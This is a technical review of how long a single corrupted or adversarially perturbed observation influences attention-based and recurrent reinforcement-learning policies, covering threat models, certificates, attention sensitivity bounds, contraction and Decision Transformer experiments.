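# How Long a Corrupted Observation Affects Attention-Based and Long-Context Policies

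## How one corrupted observation reaches later decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting step by step in an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame, a list of joint angles, or text returned by a search tool, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number whose total over time it should maximize. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and today it is nearly always a neural network. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment. Unlike the inputs in an ordinary test set, the policy's later inputs in a rollout depend partly on its own actions.

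An observation can be wrong because a sensor fails, a GPS reading drifts, or an attacker changes an image in a way no person would notice. Most of the theory on wrong observations assumes that the policy looks only at the newest one, as Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. When a policy keeps a record of the past, it also matters how long one wrong observation keeps influencing later decisions.

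### Policies that keep a record

Agents need a record of past observations because a single observation is often not enough. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Wen, Lin et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, where one image does not show how fast the other cars are moving. One standard solution is a window policy, which stores the last K steps unchanged (K is the window length) and rereads all of them at every decision. The other is a recurrent policy, which keeps only a hidden state of fixed size and updates it at each step by a rule of the form $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the new observation. Old observations then affect decisions only through $h_t$, and their influence fades at a rate that depends on the network.

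The Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is a window policy. It is a transformer trained on recorded runs to predict the next action. Each time step gives the network three tokens, in this order: the return-to-go (the reward still to be earned), the state and the action. The last K steps therefore make 3K tokens, and the network outputs its next action at the position of the newest state. At test time the user sets the first return-to-go to the total reward the agent should achieve, for example 3,600 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After every step the program subtracts the reward just received, appends the new tokens and discards everything older than K steps. K was 20 for Hopper and two other walking and running robots, 30 for three Atari games and 50 for Pong.

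The older slots matter to this policy. When Chen and colleagues cut the window to K = 1, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The change on Qbert was within the noise. Since the older slots can improve the actions this much, a corrupted observation in one of them can presumably make the actions worse.

### Three channels

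Write $a_t$ for the action at step t. A window policy π then computes

$$a_t = \pi(o_{t-K+1},\, a_{t-K+1},\, \ldots,\, o_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t),$$

to which a Decision Transformer adds the returns-to-go. Suppose that at step j the policy receives a false observation $\tilde o_j$, and that every other observation in the run is a correct reading.

The false observation stays in the window from step j through step j+K−1, so it is an input to exactly K decisions. This is direct persistence, the only part of the effect with a fixed end. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include it in their attack model for agents that choose each action from several recent frames. Their adversary distorts a frame once, when the agent first observes it, and the distortion remains whenever the agent reuses that frame. They argue that this is realistic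 because an attacker who can reach the agent's sensors cannot necessarily reach its memory.

The window also holds the policy's own past actions. While $\tilde o_j$ is in view, it may change any action from $a_j$ to $a_{j+K-1}$, and the last of these stays in the window through step $j+2K-2$. If $K = 20$ and the false observation arrives at step 100, it leaves the window after step 119, but the action chosen at step 119 remains through step 138. The actions chosen from step 120 to step 138 can differ because of these earlier actions, and they enter the window too. The window length therefore doesn't limit how long the effect can last. Whether it dies out depends on how strongly the policy's actions follow its earlier ones.

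Some evidence suggests that policies track the past less accurately when their own actions produced the history, even without an attack. *BPP* (2026), a study of robots that learn by imitation from long histories, compared policies trained to predict the next 10 actions with policies trained to predict the next 50. On expert recordings, the internal features of both kinds tracked the relevant past, which in one task was the number of buttons already pressed. In the policies' own rollouts, these features lost far more accuracy in the 10-action policies than in the 50-action ones. A false observation that changes a few actions also moves the history away from the training data.

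The third channel is the environment. In the usual model of observation attacks, the next state depends only on the true state and the action, so a corrupted observation can affect the environment only through the action the policy takes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that locates itself by GPS. An error in the reading does not move the car, but a route planned from the wrong position can run it into a wall. Later correct readings cannot undo the crash, so the policy continues from a worse state even though its observations are accurate again.

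A Decision Transformer also keeps a trace of past events in its return-to-go. The program computes each return-to-go by subtracting the latest reward from the previous value, so a reward that the agent missed at step 105 still affects the value at step 900, long after step 105 has left the context window.

Indirect persistence is the influence of a corrupted observation through recorded actions and the changed environment. It can be brief, as when a balancing robot wobbles and recovers, or it can last to the end of the run. It never begins if all K actions from $a_j$ to $a_{j+K-1}$ are the same as they would have been with the true observation. In that case, at step j+K the environment is in the same state as in the clean run, the recorded actions match, and the false observation has left the window, so the two runs are identical from then on, given the same random draws. If even one of those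 actions changes, the effect can continue beyond that step.

### Limits on the corruption

No policy can withstand arbitrary corruption at every step, so every guarantee assumes a threat model, which specifies what corruption is possible. The threat model matters more for a window policy than for a memoryless one because it determines how much corruption can accumulate in the window.

A per-step bound limits the error in each observation but allows every observation to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues define, for each true state, a set of neighbouring states that the adversary may show in its place. In their experiments, this set contains every observation whose coordinates all stay within a fixed distance of their true values. That distance is 1/255 of the pixel range in Atari games and 0.075 for Hopper's normalised state. They also assume that the adversary looks only at the current state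 and always distorts a given state in the same way.

A total budget B limits the whole run at once. Kumar and colleagues measure the perturbations $\epsilon_t$ of all steps together by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and require

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

The adversary can spread the budget evenly across steps or save it for the steps that matter, which in Pong are those when the ball approaches the paddle.

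Under sparse corruption, at most k of the K stored observations are altered, each by any amount. This model suits a camera that drops out briefly, or a tool that returns a false answer among many correct ones. Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced an early attack of a similar kind. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the adversary can attack at only some of the time steps and uses them to lure the agent towards a chosen state.

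### Guarantees for one step and for a whole run

A per-step certificate is a proof that one action does not change, or changes only a little, under any perturbation that the threat model allows. Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, the share of actions in a rollout that provably stay the same. An agent with a low rate can still play well under attack. One of their agents kept the maximum Pong score of 21 although the method could certify none of its actions. A stronger attack than the one tested might lower that score.

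A trajectory certificate is a proof about the whole run, for instance that the expected total reward stays above a threshold or that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Per-step certificates together form a trajectory certificate if they hold at every step. Kumar and colleagues observe that if one of them fails, the resulting guarantee on total reward becomes trivial or takes too much computation. They therefore certify total reward directly, by adding random noise to the observations, and allow individual actions to change.

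Zhang and colleagues did prove a bridge between the two for policies that read only the current observation. The loss of value under the worst adversary is at most a constant α times the largest change that an allowed false observation can make in the policy's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and γ is the discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The bound is weak over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 $R_{\max}$. The bound is then informative only if no allowed false observation, in any state, shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

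None of this transfers to a window policy if the certificate covers only the newest observation. For example, a policy might always act on the previous observation, $a_t = f(o_{t-1})$. Changing the newest observation cannot alter its current action, so the per-step certification rate for that slot is 100%, but every false observation still has its full effect one step late. Real policies are less extreme but have the same gap. A certificate for the newest slot holds the rest of the window fixed. If the fixed part is the clean history, the proof does not apply once a false observation has entered the window. If it is the history the policy actually received, the proof shows only that the action is stable, and the stable action may be wrong.

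Treating the entire window as the state can fix this, but the allowed perturbations must then cover all K observation slots together. A proof that lets the adversary choose every slot afresh at each step is valid but pessimistic, since a real adversary cannot change the false observations it has already planted.

*MotionVLA* (2026) measures how corrupting past camera frames affects a robot policy that follows language instructions. The policy reads a short sequence of these frames through a separate branch of the network. The experiment covered parts of the past frames, changed their appearance and dropped some entirely, but left the current image clean. Average success on two simulated tasks fell from 58.0% to 57.5%, 54.5% and 49.0% as the corruption went from mild to severe. A comparison policy without the history branch scored 45.5% on clean inputs, so even a badly corrupted history was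 no worse than none. Because the corruption was random and affected the history throughout each run, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of one bad frame lasts or what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

### The numbers for a window of twenty

Some arithmetic with K = 20, the value in the Decision Transformer's walking tasks, illustrates how the window changes the scale of the problem. This is a calculation, not an experimental result.

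Suppose an adversary corrupts one step in twenty of a 1,000-step run (steps 1, 21, 41 and so on up to 981). A policy that reads only the current observation receives a false input at 50 decisions, or 5%. The window policy receives one at every decision, because each false observation leaves the window just as the next one enters. Many of the actions may be unchanged despite the false inputs. But a per-step argument that needs clean inputs at most steps does not apply to the window policy, because none of its steps have entirely clean inputs.

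The size of the perturbation grows too. If each observation can be off by e in ℓ2 norm, twenty of them together can be off by

$$\sqrt{20 e^2} = e\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47e.$$

A certificate that tolerates a joint change of size r therefore covers a per-step bound of only about 0.22r. With Pong's window of 50, the joint change can be about 7.1 times the per-step bound. If the bound applies to each coordinate separately, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it does not grow with the window, but the adversary controls more coordinates, 220 instead of 11 in Hopper.

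| Threat model | What it limits | Largest joint ℓ2 change in a 20-step window |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step bound | every observation, to at most e | about 4.47e |
| Total budget | all perturbations of the run together, to at most B | B |
| Sparse corruption | the number of false observations, to at most k of 20 | no limit on size |

The total budget already limits the sum, so it does not grow with the window. The adversary still gains, because corrupting a frame uses the budget only once and the policy reads that frame twenty times.

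### Nineteen clean observations

The window can also reduce the harm from a corrupted observation. After one corruption, a policy with K = 20 still holds nineteen correct observations, while a memoryless policy has only the corrupted one. Suppose a policy acts on the average of its stored observations. An error of size d in one of them shifts the average by d/20 for twenty steps, whereas a memoryless policy has an error of d for one step. If small errors are harmless and large ones cause failure, the window policy is much safer. Averaging does not protect against sparse corruption, because the adversary can make d arbitrarily large. A policy that acts on the median would still be safe, because one corrupted value among twenty cannot push the median outside the range of the correct ones.

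A transformer assigns each stored token an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1, according to how well the token's content matches a query computed from the current position. A corrupted observation therefore affects its own weight and can receive far more than an equal share. In a game where the agent must pick up a key early in order to open a door later, Chen and colleagues found that the weights peaked around the moments when the agent took the key and reached the door. A corrupted observation at such a moment would probably have more influence than one in between.

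An agent can also use its history to detect a false report. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe a small game in which the adversary can swap the reports of two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that call for opposite actions, but cannot disguise a third state, $s_3$, which always leads to $s_1$. An agent that remembers having just been in $s_3$ knows it is in $s_1$ whatever the new observation shows, while a memoryless agent can be fooled. Adding a fourth state lets the adversary make the agent less certain, and the adversary would then probably shift its false reports accordingly. Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that in some games no history-dependent policy is best for every starting state.

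Experiments with recurrent policies point the same way when the policies are trained against an adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked simulated robots at every step, so that the whole history was slightly false. They trained agents against an adversary that learned alongside them, and recorded each agent's lowest reward across six kinds of attack. Among the agents trained this way, those with a recurrent network did better than memoryless ones on all four robots, for example 3,219 against 2,213 on Walker2d and 716 against 33 on Ant, though the spread between episodes was large. Without that training, memory helped little. The recurrent agent's worst reward was −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah, where the memoryless agent's was −660.

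## An attention window compared with a recurrent memory

Suppose one observation is wrong by an amount d and every later observation is the same as in the clean run. We can then compare a window policy with a recurrent policy by how much of d remains in each policy's memory after a lag of n steps.

### One error in three kinds of memory

The simplest recurrent memory is a running average,

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,o_t.$$

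The false observation shifts h by 0.1d when it arrives, and each later step multiplies the remaining shift by 0.9. At lag n the shift is therefore $0.1 \times 0.9^n d$, which never reaches zero. The plain 20-step average shifts by d/20 for twenty steps, after which the shift is zero. Attention weights are not fixed, and in the worst case nearly all the weight stays on the false observation until it leaves the window.

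| Lag | Running average | Plain 20-step average | Attention, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100d | 0.050d | about d |
| 6 | 0.053d | 0.050d | about d |
| 7 | 0.048d | 0.050d | about d |
| 19 | 0.014d | 0.050d | about d |
| 20 | 0.012d | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0005d | 0 | 0 |

Summed over all lags, the running average and the plain average pass on the same total, d. The running average has passed on 88% of it by the time the window drops the false observation, so for small errors neither is much better than the other.

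The running average takes longer to recover from larger errors. If a shift below 0.01 is harmless, the running average needs 22 steps to recover from an error of 1 and 88 steps from an error of 1,000. The window needs 20 steps in both cases, but until then the larger error causes a shift of 50.

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are one setting of a more general rule, which multiplies the old content by 1 − δ and the new evidence by δ. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies memories of this kind. A large δ makes the memory quick to adapt but sensitive to noise, and a small δ does the reverse. For a single false observation, δ sets both the size of the first shift and the speed of recovery. With δ = 0.5, the first shift is half of d, and it falls below 0.001d by lag 9.

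Zhao and colleagues also show why a designer cannot always choose fast recovery. The more predictable the environment, the longer the memory should retain old evidence. If each hidden state leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, the best possible memory adds up the evidence from all observations without discounting any. A false observation then keeps its full weight for the rest of the run, and the memory recovers only if later correct observations outweigh it. They cannot do so if the true state never produces the false observation, because the memory then permanently rules out the true state.

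Other designs build in the decay. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory* (Morad, Liwicki and colleagues, 2023) describes a memory that shrinks each past input by a learned exponential factor at every step. In ablation tests, which removed parts of the design one at a time, this forgetting proved critical to performance.

### How a token raises its own weight

To compute the attention weights, the network gives each stored token i a score $s_i$, the scaled dot product of a vector computed from that token (its key) and a vector computed from the newest token (the query). The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

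$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' values, which are a third set of vectors computed from the tokens.

If 20 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.05. If one token's score rises by 3, its weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+19) = 0.51$. If it rises by 5, the weight is 0.89, and at 10 it is 0.999. A false observation changes both its key and its value, so it can be both wrong and heavily weighted. If its value is off by d, the output shifts by 0.05d at equal scores but by 0.89d after a rise of 5.

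The same mechanism can protect the policy, because a token whose score falls by 3 keeps a weight of only 0.003. A network could therefore learn to give implausible observations low scores, but an attacker would look for false observations that get high scores.

The query changes at every step, so the weight on a given token changes too. A false observation may have almost no influence for ten steps and then dominate the decision at lag 15, when the policy reaches a situation where it seems relevant. This cannot happen with the running average, because an observation's influence on it falls by a tenth at each step whatever the agent sees.

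### Bounds on the sensitivity of attention

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, changing its input by any amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, and many robustness proofs start from a Lipschitz constant. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

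Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output at position i is then a weighted average of all the tokens $x_j$, with scores $a x_i x_j$ for some constant a. If $x_i = 0$, every score is zero and the output is the plain mean. Its rate of change as $x_i$ moves away from zero is

$$a \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \ldots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N},$$

and the variance of the tokens can be as large as one likes.

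For example, let a = 1 and take a window of 20 in which the newest token and one other are 0, nine tokens are +10 and nine are −10. The variance is 90, so the output initially moves about ninety times as fast as the newest token. With ±100 in place of ±10, it moves about 9,000 times as fast. Larger changes are also amplified. In the ±10 window, raising the newest token from 0 to 0.5 gives the +10 tokens a score of 5 and the −10 tokens a score of −5, and the output jumps from 0 to 9.98. A small error in the newest observation can thus change which memories the policy uses, even if every memory is correct.

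Kim and colleagues offer two remedies. The first bounds the inputs, which makes attention Lipschitz with a constant that depends on the bound. The second computes the score from the negative squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. This L2 attention is Lipschitz on all inputs if the network uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys.

L2 attention should also treat outliers differently. It gives almost no weight to an old token far from the current query, so a wildly false observation would have little effect on later decisions. But at the step when the observation arrives, it supplies the query and is at distance zero from itself, so it would get nearly all the weight. Kim and colleagues tested L2 attention on character-level language modelling, not on control.

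Later work concentrates on bounded inputs, which is the realistic case. Transformers normalize their tokens before or after each attention layer, which caps a token's magnitude however extreme the original observation was. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token exceeds magnitude R, the Lipschitz constant of attention with a causal mask (where each token can read only itself and earlier tokens) is at most

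$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1) + n},$$

where n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices.

A Decision Transformer with K = 20 has n = 60 tokens. With R and both matrix norms equal to 1, the bound is about 19, compared with 4.6 for a single time step of three tokens. The bound grows much faster with R than with n. At R = 21.5, roughly the average token magnitude that Castin and colleagues found in a version of the language model BERT, the bound for n = 60 rises to about 6,250.

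Their bound grows with the square root of the window length, and they showed that specially constructed inputs reach this rate. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the measured sensitivity of BERT's layers grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of the length. In a trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors.

The worst case resembles the captured window described above. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound that depends on how the attention is spread. One factor in the bound is the norm of the attention weight matrix, which is near 1 when the weights are uniform and reaches $\sqrt{N}$, for N tokens, when every position attends only to the same token. If that token is the false observation, the network copies its error into every position, as if every observation in the window were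 wrong by d.

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives a bound for bounded inputs that does not depend on the sequence length. It differs from the bound of Castin and colleagues largely because it uses a different norm. Castin and colleagues add up the squared changes of all tokens, while Emadi's norm depends on the largest change in any one token.

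Emadi also gives an exact formula for how sensitive the attention weights are to the scores. The sensitivity is proportional to

$$\theta = 4 \max_S\, p(S)\,(1 - p(S)),$$

where p(S) is the total weight on a set S of tokens, so θ measures how evenly the weights can be split in two. Twenty equal weights give θ = 1. When one token holds 0.51, θ is still almost exactly 1, and when it holds 0.89, θ drops to 0.40. Low sensitivity is therefore no sign of safety. Once a false observation has taken most of the weight, a correct observation that arrives later has more trouble shifting it.

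In three early training runs of a 774-million-parameter model, Emadi found that attention became much more concentrated, but at least half of the attention distributions in every sampled layer stayed near the maximum sensitivity.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a July 2026 review, reports that dot-product attention is Lipschitz near any given input but not globally. These local constants limit how far a false observation can move one decision. They do not measure how the effect changes as the observation gets older, because the same constant applies whether it is one step old or nineteen.

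### When a window forgets exactly, and when it doesn't

If later observations are the same as they would have been without the error, a policy that reads only its last K observations chooses exactly the action it would have chosen without the error after K steps. The Deep Transformer Q-Network in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) is such a policy. It takes the last K observations as input, without actions or rewards, and chooses the action to which it assigns the highest expected return. It carries nothing else from one step to the next, so the result holds whatever the network's weights are.

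The Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), a transformer adapted for reinforcement learning, stores the internal activations of earlier steps in a cache and reuses them. Those activations depended on still older observations, so a false observation can affect decisions after its own step has left the cache. Its reach is still limited to roughly one cache length per layer.

A window that includes the policy's own actions has no such limit. Consider a controller that reads its last four observations and its previous action:

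$$u_t = -g\,\frac{o_t + o_{t-1} + o_{t-2} + o_{t-3}}{4} + b\,u_{t-1}.$$

Here u is the action, g is a gain, and b sets how strongly the controller repeats itself. If one observation is too high by d and later observations do not change, the action is too low by the following amounts, in units of gd.

| Lag | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
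| 2 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.469 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.234 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

With b = 0 the error drops to exactly zero after four steps. With b = 0.5 it keeps growing while the false observation is in the window and then halves at each step. With b = 1 it stays at gd forever after the false observation leaves the window. When b is not zero, the controller is a recurrence with the previous action as its hidden state. In a real run the environment would respond to the wrong actions, and later observations would often push the controller back toward the correct ones. The table leaves out this feedback to isolate the policy's own memory.

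The Decision Transformer for Hopper reads nineteen past actions. If its action depended linearly on them, the error would be certain to fade whenever the absolute values of the nineteen coefficients added up to less than 1. Coefficients of 0.04 each add up to 0.76, so the error would fade. At 0.06 each, the sum is 1.14, and the error would grow until the motors reached their limits. A trained transformer is not linear, but near a given history its derivatives with respect to the past actions act as these coefficients, and a researcher can compute them by backpropagation.

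### Contraction

Past errors fade in a recurrent network if the network is contracting, meaning that two hidden states that receive the same inputs approach each other at a geometric rate. After a single false observation, the clean and corrupted runs have different hidden states but receive the same observations, so the difference between their hidden states shrinks at that rate.

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, set out when this holds. One simple type of recurrent network mixes a fraction α of new content into its state at each step. For this type, the gap between two hidden states shrinks by at least the factor

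$$\kappa = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\|W\|$$

per step, where W is the matrix applied to the old state. The network contracts if ‖W‖ is below 1. The linear recurrent unit, a newer design, multiplies each component of its state by a fixed number. The standard way of setting these numbers keeps their absolute values below 1, so this unit always contracts. The rate can still be slow. If the largest factor is 0.99, the gap takes up to 69 steps to halve, and if it is 0.999, up to 693.

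The most common recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, use learned gates to control how much old content to keep, and ordinary training does not make them contract. Wang and colleagues construct a GRU with two memory cells as a counterexample. Its second cell follows

$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2w_{t-1}),$$

which leaves w unchanged both at 0 and at about 0.96. Two copies of the network that start at these values never come closer, whatever observations they share.

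In their construction the observations do not reach this cell, so it shows only that a GRU can retain its starting state. With a small change, a false observation can also alter the state permanently. The change is to add $5o_t$ inside the tanh and start the cell at its other stable value, −0.96, where it rests while the observations are 0. A single false reading of 0.5 moves the cell to −0.22, and it then returns to −0.96. A single false reading of 1 moves it to 0.02, and it then climbs to 0.96 over about twenty steps and stays there.

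Tasks often need a switch like this. An agent that sees a cue once and must act on it 200 steps later has to keep the cue's effect in its hidden state. Requiring fast contraction would prevent a false cue from misleading the agent permanently, but it would also make the agent forget the cues it needs.

### Experiments on noisy, flickering and stale observations

Comparisons of recurrent and transformer memories have had mixed results. Esslinger and colleagues found that their transformer learned faster and reached higher success rates than a recurrent Q-network with an LSTM on nearly all of their partially observable tasks. But Morad and colleagues report an earlier benchmark of many memory models in which the GRU ranked first.

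The experiment closest to corrupted observations is in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, by Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025). They trained agents on recorded data without rewards, then tested them on new tasks with three simulated robots. In one setting they added random noise to every observation. In the other, called "flickering", they replaced the observation with zeros with probability 0.2 at each step.

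In five of the six combinations of robot and setting, agents without memory scored less than half as well as an agent that saw the true state. Stacking the last four observations and actions helped on two robots but hurt performance on the third, Cheetah. A GRU over 32 steps did better than the stack on Cheetah and Quadruped and about as well on Walker.

Jeen and colleagues then replaced the GRU with a transformer or a state-space model (a type of linear recurrent network) of the same hidden size and repeated the Walker test with flickering. Both scored lower than the GRU in every variant, and training collapsed when the GRU was replaced in all parts of the agent. The GRU's advantage may therefore reflect how easily it trains more than how well it recovers from a zeroed frame. The experiment can't separate the two, because an average 32-step history contains six or seven zeroed frames, and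 fewer than one in a thousand contains none.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether memories can replace outdated content. In their Endless T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor, turns left or right at the end, and enters the next corridor. A cue at the start of each corridor gives the correct turn and cancels the previous cue. The agent succeeds only if it takes every turn correctly. They trained each memory design ten times per configuration and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes.

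| Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | Fast and Forgetful Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10, fixed length 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10, fixed length 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 10, random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM succeeded at least 98% of the time in fourteen of the sixteen configurations. Fast and Forgetful Memory did well when all corridors had the same length but failed when lengths varied and there were several corridors. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that it failed because its decay is rule-based, whereas the LSTM's forget gate can respond to what the agent currently sees. When they replaced the LSTM with a recurrent network without gates, it succeeded in far fewer settings, and a GRU fell in between.

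The transformer's result is harder to interpret. GTrXL was at chance level even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite, so its failures with ten corridors are not evidence that attention keeps relying on stale cues. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute its poor performance to unstable training when rewards are rare. In their other task, the agent must find a coloured cube. On the easiest version, which gives frequent feedback, GTrXL succeeded every time and the LSTM 52% of the time. Every design scored zero on the two harder versions.

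A memory that overwrites well should also discard a false cue quickly. In the Endless T-Maze, an LSTM that received one false cue would presumably take one wrong turn and then follow the next cue correctly. But if a false cue arrived halfway down a corridor, the LSTM might overwrite the true one, while a window policy would still have both and could in principle weigh them against each other. Shchendrigin and colleagues did not test either case, because every cue in their maze was true when the agent saw it.

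None of these experiments measures recovery from a single corruption. Jeen et al. measured average return with corruption throughout each run, and Esslinger et al. and Shchendrigin et al. measured success rates without any false observations. Zhang et al. attacked recurrent agents at every step, so their tests don't measure recovery either.

A direct test would run the same trained policy twice with the same random seed, change one observation in the second run, and count the steps until the actions agree again to within some tolerance. If both runs received the later observations from the clean run, the count would reflect only the policy's memory. If the simulator responded to each run's actions instead, the count would also include the effect of the changed environment. When both runs receive the same later observations, the count for the Deep Transformer Q-Network cannot exceed the window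 length, but the architecture sets no such limit for a GRU or for a transformer that reads its own past actions.

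## Decision Transformers with corrupted, missing or drifting histories

A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs and then chooses actions from its own recent history, so a fault can enter through the training data or through that history at test time. Most experiments with false data concern the training data. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer addresses a third problem, an opponent whose actions change the outcome.

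### Corrupted training data

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards in recorded runs and trained policies on the result. Random corruption moved each coordinate of a chosen state or action by up to one standard deviation, or replaced a reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption replaced a state or action with a nearby one, found by search, to which a separately trained agent gave a low value, or reversed the sign of a reward.

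The tasks covered three simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a robot hand that opens a door, uses a hammer and moves an object (the Adroit tasks). Training data was scarce; for example, Xu and colleagues kept only 20 runs for the running robot HalfCheetah. The transformer policies read 20 steps of history. Scores are averages over nine tasks and four training runs per task, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

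| Corrupted part | Plain, random | Robust, random | Plain, adversarial | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Average | 45.1 | 57.8 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

"Plain" is the ordinary Decision Transformer and "robust" is the Robust Decision Transformer, which Xu and colleagues propose. Even the plain version did well compared with a memoryless policy trained to imitate the same randomly corrupted data, which averaged 31.1, and with methods that learn a value function, which did worse still. But with the full MuJoCo datasets, the best value-learning method scored 47.0, close to the plain Decision Transformer's 48.9.

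Adversarial corruption of states did slightly less damage than random noise. The attack was probably poorly suited to the Decision Transformer, because it lowered the value estimates of a different agent and a Decision Transformer learns no value function.

The robust version makes three changes to training, the first of which is embedding dropout. A Decision Transformer converts each state, action and return-to-go into an embedding vector before the attention layers process it. Embedding dropout sets each coordinate of these vectors to zero with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2 in the main experiments, so that the network cannot depend heavily on any one feature. Under state corruption, this worked better than hiding whole states or raw coordinates such as a single joint angle. Xu and colleagues explain that corrupted runs contain less redundant information, so hiding whole elements removes too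 much. Dropout probabilities of 0.5 or more could hurt performance.

The second change gives less weight to training examples that the network predicts badly. If the predicted action is a distance δ from the recorded one, the example gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}.$$

In the Kitchen tasks, β was 30, so an action off by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.74 and one off by 0.5 gets only 0.0006. The robust version also predicts rewards and applies the same weighting to them.

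The third change starts halfway through training. When a recorded action or reward has an unusually large prediction error, the program overwrites it in the dataset with the network's prediction. By then, 80 to 90% of the actions it flagged were corrupted. Xu and colleagues did not correct states this way, because networks that also had to predict states did worse on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks.

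### False data in training and false data in the window

All the scores above come from tests with clean observations. Corrupted training data affects the policy through its weights, so the harm is present at every decision until someone retrains the network. A false observation at test time leaves the weights unchanged and affects the policy directly only while it is in the window. A good score after training on corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle false observations at test time. Two of the three changes in the robust version only reweight or repair the training data, so they have no role at test time.

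The problems do overlap when the corrupted training data consists of states. With 30% of states corrupted, a 20-step training window contains six false states on average, but the recorded actions were chosen from the true states. The network therefore gets practice in acting correctly despite noise in its window. However, Xu and colleagues added the noise after the runs had ended, so the false states in the training data never affected the robot's later actions or states. At test time, a false observation can change the action and therefore the rest of the history.

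In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained policies on data with random corruption in the states, actions and rewards, then perturbed the observations at test time by up to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 per coordinate. In one version the error was random. In the other, the program drew 50 false states at each step and showed the policy being tested the one that most changed the action of a separately trained, memoryless policy.

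The plain Decision Transformer's score fell substantially as the noise grew. The robust version stayed fairly stable up to a noise level of 0.5 on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the MuJoCo robots to future work.

The attack was weak against a window policy because it chose each false state to mislead a policy that reads only the newest observation. It did not exploit the other nineteen slots or the transformer's attention weights. It also altered every observation, so after the first 20 steps the window held only perturbed ones. The experiment therefore measures tolerance to constant noise, and it does not show how much of the decline in the plain model's score came from the newest observation and how much from the older ones.

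On the Kitchen tasks, a longer history improved the plain Decision Transformer's scores after training on corrupted data. It did not help in the same way on the MuJoCo tasks, where the policy depended more on the return-to-go. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because rewards are rare in the Kitchen tasks, so the return-to-go changes little from step to step and contains little information. The policy therefore has to use its history to work out what it has already done.

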